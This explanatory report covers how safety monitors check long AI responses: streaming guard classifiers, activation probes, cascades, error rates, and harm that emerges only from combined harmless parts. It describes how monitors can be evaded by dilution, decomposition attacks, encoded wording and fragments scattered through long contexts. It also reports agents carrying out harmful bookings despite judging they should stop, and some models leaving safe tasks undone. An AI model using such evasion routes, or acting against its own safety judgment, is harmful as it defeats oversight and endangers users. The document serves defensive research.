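# Monitoring long AI responses for harm that builds up gradually

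## How text is monitored while a model writes it

Output monitoring uses a second system to check what a language model writes. This system can intervene when the text might help someone do harm. Companies use it because training a model to refuse dangerous requests still fails too often against people who deliberately try to get around that training. Long responses are harder to check because a dangerous passage may be surrounded by pages of harmless text, or because parts that are harmless on their own may together give someone a usable means of doing harm.

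### Tokens and streaming

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. To produce one, the model takes the user's prompt and everything it has written so far, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and draws one. That token joins the text and the calculation runs again. In the notation of *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), the model draws the token oₜ from

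P(oₜ | x, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁),

where x is the prompt and o₁ to oₜ₋₁ are the tokens already written. Those tokens form the prefix. There is no finished draft behind them: when the model has written 500 tokens, the 501st does not exist yet, so a monitor has only the prefix to go on. Its aim, in the same paper's formulation, is to identify an unsafe sequence as early as possible while the text unfolds.

An application can wait for the full response or show it piece by piece. According to OpenAI's *Streaming API responses*, the company's API by default generates the entire output before sending it. With streaming turned on, the user can start reading while the model is still writing, which matters most for long answers.

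Model outputs have been getting longer. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hundreds of models. The average output grew from about 150 tokens to about 400, and the average prompt from about 1,500 to over 6,000. They attribute the growth in output mostly to reasoning, the intermediate steps that some models write before their answer. Models built to reason went from a negligible share of traffic in early 2025 to more than half by the end of that year.

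So the typical response was still hundreds of tokens long, and responses of many thousands were the exception. But Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives a limit of 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, for a single response from that model, which was released in September 2026. Long documents and large pieces of code use part of that limit. Agents can also produce a lot of text over many requests. An agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it writes a message or calls a tool such as a web search, reads the result, and writes again. One task may take dozens of rounds, so the average length per request doesn't show how much text the whole task produces.

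### Where a monitor can sit

The earliest place to monitor is the prompt. A monitor there can block a request before the model writes anything, but it has to predict what the answer would be. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) points out that such a monitor must therefore reject every prompt that could produce harm from any model, including prompts that the model in use would have refused or answered harmlessly.

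A monitor on the output judges the text the model wrote. It is often a guard model, a separate model trained or prompted to label text as safe or unsafe. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes two kinds. The generative version reads a safety policy along with the conversation and writes its verdict as text. The streaming version is a language model with two small classifiers attached. One labels the prompt, and the other labels each token of the response as it arrives. This second classifier makes the streaming version a streaming classifier, which scores a response repeatedly while the model is writing it. Other guard models reason at length before deciding. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* introduces one that works directly from whatever written policy an operator supplies. OpenAI acknowledges that this guard can be slow and expensive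 to run, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it.

The third place is inside the model. For each token it processes, a language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations or hidden states, and an activation probe is a small classifier that reads them. The simplest is linear. It multiplies the activation vector xⱼ of each token by a learned vector of weights w and averages the results over the n tokens:

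score = (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ.

The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe itself. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The best did about as well as full language models prompted for the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and the work informed probes that Google now runs in Gemini. The researchers tested probes only on inputs and left outputs to future work, so their accuracy figures don't carry over to a response in progress, though the technique does. *PGuard* (2026) uses the hidden state at each token to score the safety of the text so far, during the same computation that predicts the next token. This requires access to the model's internals, which most businesses that rent a model from its developer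 don't have.

### What happens when a monitor fires

According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a streaming classifier can stop a response while Claude is writing it. The stream then ends with the stop reason "refusal" and details that can include a category, such as cyber. To continue the conversation, the developer has to remove or rephrase the offending turn, or retry the request on another Claude model. Anthropic distinguishes this from a refusal that the model itself writes, which reaches the user as ordinary text.

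A system can also withhold text until the checks have finished. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes a toolkit that does this by default. The toolkit's faster setting sends output straight to the user while the checks run, and OpenAI warns that harmful content may briefly appear before a check triggers.

Escalation means passing a doubtful case to a stronger monitor. In a cascade, a monitor that needs little compute reads everything, and one that needs more reads only what the first passes on. Kramár and colleagues' system clears a request if the probe's score is below a lower cut-off, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and sends anything in between to a language model. It missed fewer attacks than the language model alone, while consulting that model in fewer than 10% of cases. The cascade in *PGuard* passes on only what its first stage flags. In both designs, a case that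 scores low at the first stage never reaches the second. This is a particular worry for cumulative harm, because every part would probably score low.

The mildest action is to record the case for later review. This interrupts nobody, so more false alarms are acceptable, and the records can reveal patterns that a single response does not. OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all tool-using work in its external deployment of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, partly to see what the model does, and reports that the monitoring takes significant computing power. A record made after the event cannot undo harm, such as an agent sending stolen data to someone.

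### View, cadence and score

These systems look very different, but *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes any monitor by three choices. The *view* is the part of the text the monitor receives. The *cadence* is when it evaluates the text. The *score* is the rule that turns the view into a number for how suspicious the text is. The scheme was designed for conversations between users, agents and tools, and counts in messages, but it works equally well with tokens.

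A guard model that reads a finished answer sees the whole text but checks it only once. Streaming Qwen3Guard checks at every token, using all the text so far. For comparison, the Qwen Team also ran the generative version of Qwen3Guard every 32 tokens, each time feeding it the entire response so far. Although this version checked less often, it needed far more computing as responses grew because it kept rereading old text. The simplest monitor that Pramod and colleagues tested reads only the agent's current message and rates the action in it from 1 to 10.

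How well a monitor detects attacks depends heavily on what it is asked to rate. Pramod and colleagues compared several monitors, two of which read the entire conversation so far. One rated the intent behind the tasks taken together, and the other rated what the agent was doing at that moment. The researchers tested both on prompt injection, an attack in which a malicious instruction reaches the agent inside something it reads, such as an email. The intent monitor was hardly better than chance at telling attacks from harmless runs, while the action monitor was nearly perfect.

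### Thresholds and error rates

A score triggers action only when it reaches a threshold set by the operator. A lower threshold catches more harmful responses but also stops more harmless ones. Four numbers describe the result, and an invented example shows how they relate. Suppose a monitor is tested on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless responses, then used on real traffic, where one response in a thousand is harmful.

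| | Test set | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful responses flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Harmless responses | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Harmless responses flagged | 50 | 49,950 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| Precision | 95% | 1.8% |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.03 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, here 900 of 1,000. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 900 of 950 in the test, but 900 of 50,850 in real traffic. F1 combines precision and recall into one figure, their harmonic mean:

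F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Both columns show the same monitor with the same error rates. F1 falls from excellent to very poor only because a smaller proportion of the text is harmful. With more harmless text to flag by mistake, a larger share of the monitor's flags are wrong, which lowers precision.

Much of the work on guard models reports F1, which depends on how common harmful responses are in the test data. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a streaming classifier that stops a response once it has classified k tokens as harmful. As k increased, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. About 44% of the responses in the dataset are harmful, so the final precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of about 1.5%. If only one response in a thousand were harmful and the error rates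 stayed the same, precision would be about 6%, meaning that about 94% of interruptions would stop harmless responses.

F1 also depends on how the test set defines harm. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which an operator can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On prompts from ToxicChat, a public test set, the largest generative version scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On prompts from Aegis, another public set, it scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. The Qwen Team attributes this difference to the labellers of the two sets following different policies. It is hard to tell from these scores alone which mode is better.

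Another common measure, AUC (the area under the curve of recall plotted against false-positive rate), doesn't depend on the proportion of cases that are harmful. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its drawback is that it includes every possible threshold, even those no operator would use, such as ones that would flag half of all harmless traffic.

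Pramod and colleagues therefore report recall at a fixed false-positive rate, in their case no more than 10%, because an operator can stop or review only so many harmless cases and wants to know how much harm the monitor will catch within that limit. A small difference in AUC can hide a large difference in recall at that rate. On decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, their monitor of single messages had an AUC of 0.90 and their monitor of intent, which reads the whole conversation, had 0.96. Within the 10% limit, the single-message monitor missed about 22% of the harmful runs and the intent monitor missed about 4%.

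Allowing a false positive rate of 10% is lenient for a system that cuts people off, since one harmless response in ten can trigger an alarm. Recall at a fixed false positive rate also depends on which harmless cases are in the test. A request to defend a network can look very much like a request to attack one, so a monitor that rarely flags small talk may often flag defensive requests. For this reason, Kramár and colleagues measured false positives separately on several kinds of harmless text, including long inputs from random traffic.

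### Judging the pieces or waiting for the whole

As defined so far, these measures do not depend on when the monitor raises a flag, so a monitor that fires on the last token gets the same credit as one that fires on the tenth. *SentGuard* (2026) treats checking every token and checking only the finished response as the two ends of a range of schedules. Checking every token allows a quick alarm, but the monitor often has to judge an incomplete thought. If it checks only at the end, it has the full context but is too late to intervene while the model is writing.

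According to *Run One, Get Two* (2026), a checker trained only to judge complete text may classify finished responses accurately but fail to detect unsafe content as it emerges.

Checking more of the text at once only partly solves the problem of cumulative harm. A monitor that rereads all the text so far at every token can detect a harmful combination spread over twenty pages, which a monitor that reads one sentence at a time would miss. But it can do so only after the model has written enough of the parts, and until then the text may be indistinguishable from the start of a harmless answer. By the time the evidence is complete, a user reading the response as it streams has nearly all of the text. Withholding the response until it is finished would prevent this, but would also make every user with a harmless request wait.

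## Harm that lies in the whole and in none of the parts

A monitor can miss a dangerous passage buried in harmless text, or a danger that comes only from the combination of harmless passages. These are separate problems, and a remedy for the first, such as reading the text in small pieces, can make the second worse.

### Kinds of harm

Suppose someone wants to follow a librarian and gets a language model to write about her. If one paragraph of the response gives her home address and the hours when she is alone there, the harm is concentrated, because a reader can see it in that paragraph alone. If the same paragraph sits in the middle of a long history of her town, the harm is diluted. The paragraph is just as dangerous, but it is a small share of the text. Harm is cumulative when only the whole response reveals enough to follow her. For example, one paragraph might mention where she works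 and another what car she drives. The term "diffuse harm" covers both diluted and cumulative harm.

In deferred harm, a response starts out ambiguous and later becomes explicitly harmful, as when advice on tracing a lost friend turns into advice on following her home unnoticed. A monitor may have to wait for the explicit passage, but that passage is enough to identify the harm. People can disagree about where the harm begins, so Pramod and colleagues had language models label that point under a written protocol and checked the labels with a second, blind round of labeling.

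Encoded harm is disguised by a change of wording. The response might use a nickname for the librarian and a code word for her street, but anyone who knows the code can still see the harm in a single passage. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) gives a reason to expect monitors to miss this kind of harm, because both the models and the monitors in that study treated blunt wording as evidence of harm. Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, let through nineteen in twenty of the harmful requests that the model itself would have answered. Those were requests, but a response can be just as indirect.

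Researchers who study diluted harm usually build it on purpose. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, placed short harmful samples inside long runs of Wikipedia text, after throwing out any stretch of Wikipedia that one of their guard models flagged. This gives dilution a simple measure, the share of the words that belong to the harmful sample:

s = |x| / L,

where |x| is the length of the sample and L the length of the whole text. A 200-word passage in a 20,000-word response has a share of 1%. Cumulative harm has no such measure, since no passage can serve as x.

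The closest published match to this taxonomy comes from work on video. *Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 11,024 harmful requests to models that generate video with sound. Each request combines two to four inputs, which can be text, images, audio or video clips. The harm is classed as full if every input is harmful on its own, diluted if only some are, and composed if none are. Composed harm corresponds to cumulative harm in this report. Three reviewers judged each input alone and then the complete request. The collection contains 7,224 diluted cases and 1,450 composed ones.

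In one comparison, Jiang and colleagues kept the harmful input fixed and added harmless ones around it. Two guard models' recall fell from 79% to 60% and from 73% to 56%. This drop is a loss of sensitivity to the harmful input, not a failure to combine evidence. The requests contained only a handful of inputs, so the size of the drop may be different for long written responses.

### The formal condition

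Divide a response into parts p₁ to pₙ, and let A(text) equal 1 if the text gives someone a usable means to a given harmful aim and 0 if it doesn't. The harm is cumulative when

A(p₁, …, pₙ) = 1 and A(pᵢ) = 0 for every i.

In words, the parts achieve the harmful aim together, but none achieves it alone. In diluted harm, by contrast, A(pᵢ) equals 1 for at least one part and 0 for most of the others.

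Whether harm lies only in the whole depends on how large a part is. No single word of a threatening letter is a threat, so every harm is cumulative if the parts are small enough, and none is cumulative if the whole response counts as one part. For a human reader, the natural part is a passage that makes sense by itself, such as a paragraph. For a monitor, a part is the amount of text it reads at once.

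The guard model that Jiang and colleagues trained shows what the distinction means for a monitor's scores. Let r be the guard's risk score for the whole request and rᵢ its score for input i alone. During training they penalised the guard whenever it broke one of these rules:

composed harm: r ≥ max rᵢ + 0.2

diluted harm: r ≥ r_h − 0.05,

where r_h is the score of the one harmful input. For composed harm, then, the whole has to score clearly higher than its worst part. For diluted harm it only has to avoid scoring much lower. A third rule kept harmless combinations from scoring much higher than their parts. Together the rules raised recall on the full benchmark from 71.4% to 76.2%, a modest gain for such direct instruction.

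Here, "cumulative harm" means what *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026), a legal analysis of privacy, calls "compositional" harm, in which each step looks entirely proper. The paper uses "cumulative" for cases in which every step adds some risk that a careful reviewer could spot. It sets three conditions for compositional harm: each step is lawful, each step is necessary, and the chain as a whole moves information out of the setting in which someone shared it, with a real effect on that person. The second condition is too strict for long responses, which can contain more material than the harm requires. If a response contains six facts that help someone cause harm, and any five would be enough, no single fact is necessary, but the whole is still harmful.

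### A profile made of public facts

In the librarian's case, suppose an operator scores profiles of private people with a ten-item rubric and treats a profile as actionable, meaning that someone could use it to follow the person, once it meets five of the items. The response has six paragraphs.

| Paragraph | What it reports | Public source | Item met | Items so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She works at the library on Mill Street | Library staff page | Workplace | 1 |
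| 2 | She closes the reading room on Thursdays | Library newsletter | Working hours | 2 |
| 3 | She drives a restored yellow Citroën | Car club magazine | Car | 3 |
| 4 | She drives home along the river road | Her letter to a newspaper about roadworks | Route | 4 |
| 5 | She sings in a choir after work on Thursdays | Choir website | Weekly routine | 5 |
| 6 | She has short grey hair and wears a red coat | Photograph from a charity walk | Appearance | 6 |

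The four items missing from the profile are her home address, her telephone number, the people she lives with and the dates when she will be away.

Someone who reads only paragraph 3 learns that a librarian likes old cars. Paragraph 4 alone is about roadworks. Each paragraph meets one item of ten, and a monitor that judges them separately gets six low scores. A reader of the whole knows where the librarian will be on Thursday evening, when she will leave, what she will be driving and how to recognise her. If I(p) is the set of items that paragraph p meets, the score of the response is the number of different items in all the sets together:

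S = |I(p₁) ∪ … ∪ I(p₆)| = 6.

The union matters because repetition adds nothing. Ten paragraphs about the Citroën would still score one.

The profile becomes actionable at the fifth paragraph. Before that, it could pass for the start of a friendly piece in a local newspaper. Deleting the most suspicious-looking sentence wouldn't make the text safe, because removing any one paragraph still leaves five items. The equal weights and the threshold of five are arbitrary. A real rubric would probably give a home address much more weight than a red coat, so a single paragraph with the address might count as concentrated harm.

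### A textbook, a novel and an audit

A chemistry textbook probably contains much of what a chemist would need to make something dangerous, though no single page is harmful. It seems wrong to treat the whole book as a case of cumulative harm, as a literal reading of the condition could. The reader would still have to know which few dozen facts matter and in what order to use them, which is a large part of the work. A response that selected and arranged those facts would do that work for the reader, even if it copied every sentence from the textbook. The model did the same with the librarian's profile by gathering six facts that were already public. So A has to depend on how much work the text leaves to the reader, and a rubric should count items only where the text connects them to the same aim.

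A monitor can make the opposite mistake and flag a harmless text because its parts look harmful. If it reads the pages of a crime novel separately, it may raise an alarm at threats and violence that a reader of the whole book would recognize as part of a story. Jiang and colleagues also tested guards on inputs that look unsafe separately but are harmless together. Their own guard's false-positive rate was 13.6 percentage points lower than that of the best alternative, so guards differ considerably in how well they use context to recognize harmless text. But if a character recites a dangerous procedure that would work outside the novel, that passage is harmful regardless of the story around it.

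The security audit is a harder case. It lists the weaknesses of a company's network, explains how they combine and ranks them by how easily an attacker could use them. Each weakness may be minor, but the whole list would let someone break in. The audit therefore meets the formal condition for cumulative harm, yet it is also what the company paid for. A rubric that looks only at the text cannot distinguish a copy held by the company from one held by an attacker, because the two are identical.

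### Does the harm belong to the text or to the reader?

There are practical reasons to treat harm as a property of the text. A monitor has the text but usually can't check who the user is or what they intend, and a good set of instructions helps almost anyone who follows it. Two monitors with the same rubric should also reach the same verdict on the same text, which makes errors measurable.

The audit already shows one weakness of this view. Another comes from what the reader knows. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, studied groups of AI agents that each hold a harmless piece of someone's data. One agent can match customer numbers to names, another has a list of purchases and a third has insurance claims. By questioning all three, an attacker can work out that a customer named John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for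 one. In slightly simplified notation, the secret s is a function of the answers and of the attacker's background knowledge K:

s = g(K, a₁, …, aₘ).

The more a reader already knows (K), the fewer answers it takes to cause harm. In the librarian's case, a stranger needs five paragraphs. A colleague who already knows the librarian's workplace, hours and appearance has all five items after paragraph 4. For a reader who already knows any four items, the paragraph that supplies the fifth is harmful alone. Whether a paragraph is harmless alone therefore depends on what the reader already knows as well as on what the paragraph says.

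KC and colleagues extend this point using the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy depends on whether information moves in a way that suits the setting where someone shared it. In one invented case, a cancer survivor has a legal right not to tell an insurer about the illness. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations drafts the survivor's answers for an insurance form. The draft never mentions cancer, but it mentions regular hospital visits and a career break for health reasons, so the insurer's software raises the applicant's risk rating. A doctor could read the same draft without harming the applicant.

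The usual way to rescue the text-based view is to grade actionability by detail. An operator chooses a reference reader, such as an adult with a search engine but no special training, and asks how much of the remaining work the text saves that reader. A remark that people have habits saves almost none of it, while a timetable saves a lot. This gives the parts and the whole definite scores relative to the same background knowledge. Some evaluations already use such grades. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate each response from 1 to 5 for how fully it met a harmful request. They counted only a 5 as unsafe, so a response with most of the steps could still pass as safe.

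Grading gives a monitor something it can measure, and is probably the best available basis for judging cumulative harm. It also makes two choices explicit, who the reference reader is and how much help is too much. It doesn't settle the audit, where the text is highly actionable and the only question is whether the reader has a right to it. Estimating each user's knowledge instead has its own difficulties. Patil and colleagues instructed their agents to infer what a questioner already knew and wanted. With one model, Qwen3-32B, the share of sensitive queries blocked rose from 31% to 89%. Across the models, however, success on harmless tasks fell from 65–76% to 53–62%. The agents given these instructions also had a list of sensitive facts and a record of past queries, so the rise in blocking can't be attributed to the inference alone.

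### Testing whether parts are harmless alone

A test of cumulative harm depends on evidence that each part is harmless by itself. This problem arose early in work on models that read both images and text. *CSR-Bench* (2026) points out that if the image or the text is already unsafe, a model can pass the test by reacting to that one input, without combining the two. Several test sets therefore include pairs in which the image and text are each safe alone but unsafe together. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses two of these sets, SIUO and HoliSafe. For comparison, HoliSafe also includes pairs in which only one input is unsafe.

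Three studies from 2026 describe their checks in more detail. All three concern the model that answers a request or carries out a task, and none measures a monitor that reads another model's response.

The strictest filter comes from Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026), in *Compositional Unalignment*, who needed training examples in which an ordinary photograph and an innocent question become harmful as a pair. In one of their illustrations, the question asks for encouragement to go to a new world, which sounds like a wish for a fresh start until it appears beside a picture of someone at the edge of a high roof. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, looked at 122,218 photographs and either declined or drafted a question. Each draft then went through three checks:

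1. The model saw only the question and judged whether an assistant would simply answer it.
2. It saw the image with a description of the risky content, and judged whether that content was clearly visible.
3. It saw the image and question together and judged whether a full answer would enable harm.

Of 8,211 drafts, 3,244 failed the first check because the wording already sounded harmful, 908 failed the second and 3,349 failed the third, leaving 710. The third check rejected more than four in five of the drafts that reached it. Apparently it is difficult to write an example that is harmless in its parts but dangerous as a whole, at least when starting from everyday photographs. About three quarters of the remaining examples concern risky physical behaviour, so they cover a narrow range of harm. The procedure also has two gaps. The same model wrote and checked the examples, and no check tested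 whether the image was harmless on its own. Lee and colleagues relied on the photographs being ordinary for that.

Fu and colleagues worked with text and used a weaker rule. They took 100 harmful requests, broke each into two, three or four fragments, and scattered the fragments through a long book. At the end, they asked the model a neutral question that called for a description of the complete procedure. No fragment could state the complete harmful request ("local incompleteness"), but the fragments together had to imply it ("global sufficiency"). For example, one fragment might name only an action and another only its target. An independent judge confirmed that nearly all the sets of fragments met both rules.

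The researchers acknowledge that an incomplete fragment can still hint at harm. Some refusals may therefore have been reactions to a single suspicious fragment, so the results may overstate the models' ability to combine fragments. Even so, the drop was large. The figures below give the share of responses that did not fully meet the harmful request, averaged over 15 models.

| Form of the request | Fragments only | Within 64,000 tokens of text |
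|---|---|---|
| Stated in full | 100% | 95% |
| Two fragments | 60% | 45% |
| Three fragments | 54% | 41% |
| Four fragments | 52% | 40% |

An inability to assemble the pieces doesn't explain this. When Fu and colleagues broke up harmless requests in the same way, GPT-oss-20b reconstructed 95–100% of them. At 64,000 tokens, raising the larger GPT-oss-120b from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest increased its share of safe responses from 12% to 63%.

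*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing the formal condition. It studied computer-use agents, which operate a computer by reading screenshots and clicking. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a client named Mei Lin. One screen shows that the session is in a hot tub at 40 °C, and another shows that Mei is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. The booking is harmful even though the instruction and each screen are harmless on their own. The benchmark has 600 such scenarios, each in five versions. In one version the water is at a safe 32 °C, and in another the user's instruction includes a sentence stating the danger.

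To check that no single screen revealed the harm, the researchers showed screens one at a time to the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and asked whether to proceed. In 600 tests, it never distinguished the harmful version from the safe one at a statistically significant level. It distinguished them well when it saw all the screens together. But when the researchers removed the option to answer "unclear" for single screens, 29 and 27 of 300 tests on two kinds of page reached significance, where chance would give about 15. Some objects, such as a coin-cell battery, are risky for somebody, and the model became wary of them when it had to choose, even without knowing who was involved. How harmless a part looks therefore depends on how the question is asked, as well as on what the reader knows.

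General-purpose models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and others carried out the harmful action in 17.5–91.6% of runs, depending on the model and on whether it reasoned first. When the user stated the danger, the range fell to 1.1–22.0%. These models completed over 90% of the safe versions of the tasks, so they were capable of doing them. Claude and GPT models carried out the harmful action in at most 3.6% of runs, but in three of the five configurations they also left a third or more of the safe tasks undone.

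The agents had nearly always opened the page with the decisive fact, and they often noticed the conflict. Zhou and colleagues showed models the same pages outside the task and asked whether the action should go ahead. With reasoning turned on, the models answered "stop" for 90–97% of the harmful tasks. When doing the tasks, they still carried out 18–51% of the harms, and in 81–89% of those cases they had answered "stop" when asked.

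A model that judges the pages without having to finish a task does nearly the same job as an output monitor, so this result is mildly encouraging for monitoring. However, there were only a few pages, and all of them were part of the task, whereas a monitor on a long response would have to pick out the relevant facts from everything else. The models also answered "stop" for 9–15% of the safe versions, and few operators could accept a false alarm rate that high on ordinary traffic.

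## Judging a response before it is finished

Most guard models learn from complete responses, each with one label, safe or unsafe, but a monitor that intervenes while a model is writing has to judge unfinished ones.

Li and colleagues measured how much this mismatch reduces performance. They trained four ordinary classifiers on finished responses and tested each in two ways. In one, the classifier read the finished response and gave a single verdict. In the other, it judged the response again after every new token, as if each prefix were complete, and the response counted as harmful once the classifier had flagged a set number of prefixes. The researchers chose that number, up to ten, based on what worked best on separate data.

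| Classifier | Recall, finished text | Recall, prefixes | False-positive rate, finished text | False-positive rate, prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 96.0% | 96.5% | 3.1% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 94.5% | 90.6% | 3.2% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98.3% | 98.7% | 1.9% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 98.4% | 6.7% | 36.8% |

Three of the four classifiers caught slightly more harmful responses than before, but false alarms increased. The largest classifier flagged more than a third of harmless responses when it judged prefixes, and its macro F1 (the average of the F1 for harmful responses and the F1 for harmless ones) fell from 92.8 to 78.6. This is partly because a response of 400 tokens gives the classifier 400 chances to make a mistake. Unfinished text can also look suspicious when the full sentence is harmless, as when "The easiest way into the house is" continues with "through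 the garden gate".

### Why the final label misleads

A developer can train on prefixes instead, but then every prefix needs a label. The easiest method is to give every token the label of the finished response. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predict, Don't React* that this marks generic openings such as "I", "The" or "This" as unsafe whenever they begin an unsafe response.

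Suppose two responses to a question about locks open with the same sentence on the history of the pin tumbler lock. One then explains why cheap locks fail, and the other gives instructions for getting into a neighbour's flat. Copying each response's label to its sentences marks the opening "safe" in one response and "unsafe" in the other. Nothing in the sentence accounts for the difference, so a classifier trained on these labels will learn to rely on other clues, and the most useful one is often the prompt.

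A prefix therefore needs its own label, which developers have defined in two ways. Some labels record whether the text has already become harmful, which requires finding the onset, the first point at which the response counts as harmful. Others record a forecast of how likely the text is to become harmful.

### Finding the onset

Li and colleagues built their own monitor, the Streaming Content Monitor (SCM), around labels for individual words. Their dataset, FineHarm, contains about 29,000 pairs of prompts and responses. A language model split each response into sentences and labelled each one. The researchers then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences as harmful, and left words such as "of" and "the" unmarked. This method is crude, but they also tried asking a strong model to delete as few words as possible until a response became harmless, and found those results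 less reasonable when they checked them by hand.

During training, SCM has one scorer for tokens and another for the whole response. A third part of the training loss keeps the two consistent. It rewards a high value of

1 − c_whole + c_whole × c_token,

where c_whole is the estimated probability that the whole response is harmful and c_token is the highest score of any single token. The value is low only when the whole response scores high and no token does. In the middle-sized version of SCM, removing this part lowered macro F1 from 97.9 to 92.5. After training, the researchers discard the scorer for the whole response. The token scorer runs alone and stops the response at the fourth token it classifies as harmful.

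SCM reached a macro F1 of 95.6 to 97.9, depending on its size, about as good as the classifiers that read finished responses. It did so after reading 18% of the tokens on average, and caught about half of the harmful responses within the first 10%. Harmful responses in FineHarm average a little over 400 words, so 18% of a typical one is roughly 75 words.

The Qwen Team looked for a single turning point in each response. The two classifiers in their streaming guard, one for the prompt and one for the response, each report how severe the harm is and what category it belongs to. To train the one for the response, the team needed the onset of every unsafe response, and located it automatically:

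1. They cut the response after each token and had several language models continue from there.
2. The generative version of Qwen3Guard labelled each completed text. A prefix became a candidate if at least 85% of its continuations were unsafe or controversial, a cut-off that agreed well with human labels in a pilot.
3. A much larger model read each candidate prefix by itself and judged whether it was already unsafe, without guessing what might follow.

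The onset is the first token that passes both checks. That token and all later ones receive the label of the finished response, and all earlier tokens count as safe. The last step is necessary because some models will write harmful text after almost any opening, so even an innocent word can have mostly harmful continuations.

In use, the guard flags a response only after two unsafe or controversial verdicts in a row, so that one odd token can't end a conversation. Its F1 scores are about two points below those of the generative version, which reads the finished text. To test the guard's timing, annotators marked the earliest unsafe sentence in 813 unsafe responses, and its first flag fell inside that sentence in nearly 86% of cases. Responses that included the model's reasoning were harder, and in a set of 569, the guard detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens about 67% of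 the time.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) reports that 141,599 of the 144,721 unsafe responses in its first training set were harmful from the first token, because the models that wrote them had simply started answering. When the label almost never changes partway through a response, a guard can learn to do well by judging the prompt and repeating that verdict at every token. The researchers checked for this with pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. Their guard judged both responses correctly in 13.9% of pairs, whereas a guard that looked only at the prompt would get no pair right because it would give both responses the same verdict.

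They then generated another 106,043 responses, pairing each safe response with an unsafe one that answered the same prompt in similar words. About half of the unsafe responses begin with a harmless passage. The researchers generated that passage and the harmful part separately, so they knew exactly where the harm began. After they trained a copy of the guard on this set and averaged its weights with the original's, average F1 on six public test sets rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false positives fell from 1,465 to 912. Some of this gain may not carry over to other data, because the researchers decided what to generate partly by studying the guard's errors on those six sets, although they did screen out copies of the test items.

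An earlier attempt raised the share of correct pairs from 13.9% to 88% but improved F1 by only 0.16 points. Different models had written the safe and unsafe responses, and Lenin and colleagues think the guard had partly learned to tell the models' writing apart. So even a test with matched pairs can mislead if the safe and unsafe responses differ in style.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, do without token labels altogether. They reason that a guard trained on finished responses must assemble its verdict from signals at individual tokens, so a monitor could read those signals directly. Their tool is a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a model's activations into a long list of features, most of which are zero at any given token. They took complete responses, safe and unsafe, recorded the highest value that each feature reached in each response, and scored feature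 j by

sⱼ = (mean in unsafe responses − mean in safe responses) / (sum of the two standard deviations).

The monitor keeps the highest-scoring features, typically 32. At each new token, it multiplies each feature's current value by its score, adds up the results and stops the response if the total exceeds a threshold. Its average F1 on three sets of responses was 84.3, against 77.0 for the best competing streaming monitor. The lead comes from SafeRLHF, where it scored 88.8 and the other monitor 63.7. On BeaverTails, it scored about three points lower than the other monitor.

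Fang and colleagues also compared the timing of alarms on 300 responses in which annotators had marked the unsafe tokens. SCM and Qwen3Guard's streaming version tended to raise alarms before the first marked token, while NExT-Guard's alarms matched the marks more closely. The researchers interpret the early alarms as a sign that SCM and Qwen3Guard react to keywords. That may be right, but every response in the test becomes harmful, so the results can't distinguish lucky guesses from good predictions. Distinguishing them would require also testing the monitors on harmless responses with similar openings.

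### Forecasting the rest of the response

For a forecaster, firing before the onset is the aim. An early case is the output classifier that Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built at Anthropic to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One classifier reads the user's input and another reads the output. At each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the full response will turn out to be harmful. Its training loss is

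L = λ · L_next + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ),

where y is the label of the finished response, pₜ is the prediction after t tokens, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from the label. L_next is the usual loss for predicting the next token, which the researchers kept as a stabiliser with weight λ.

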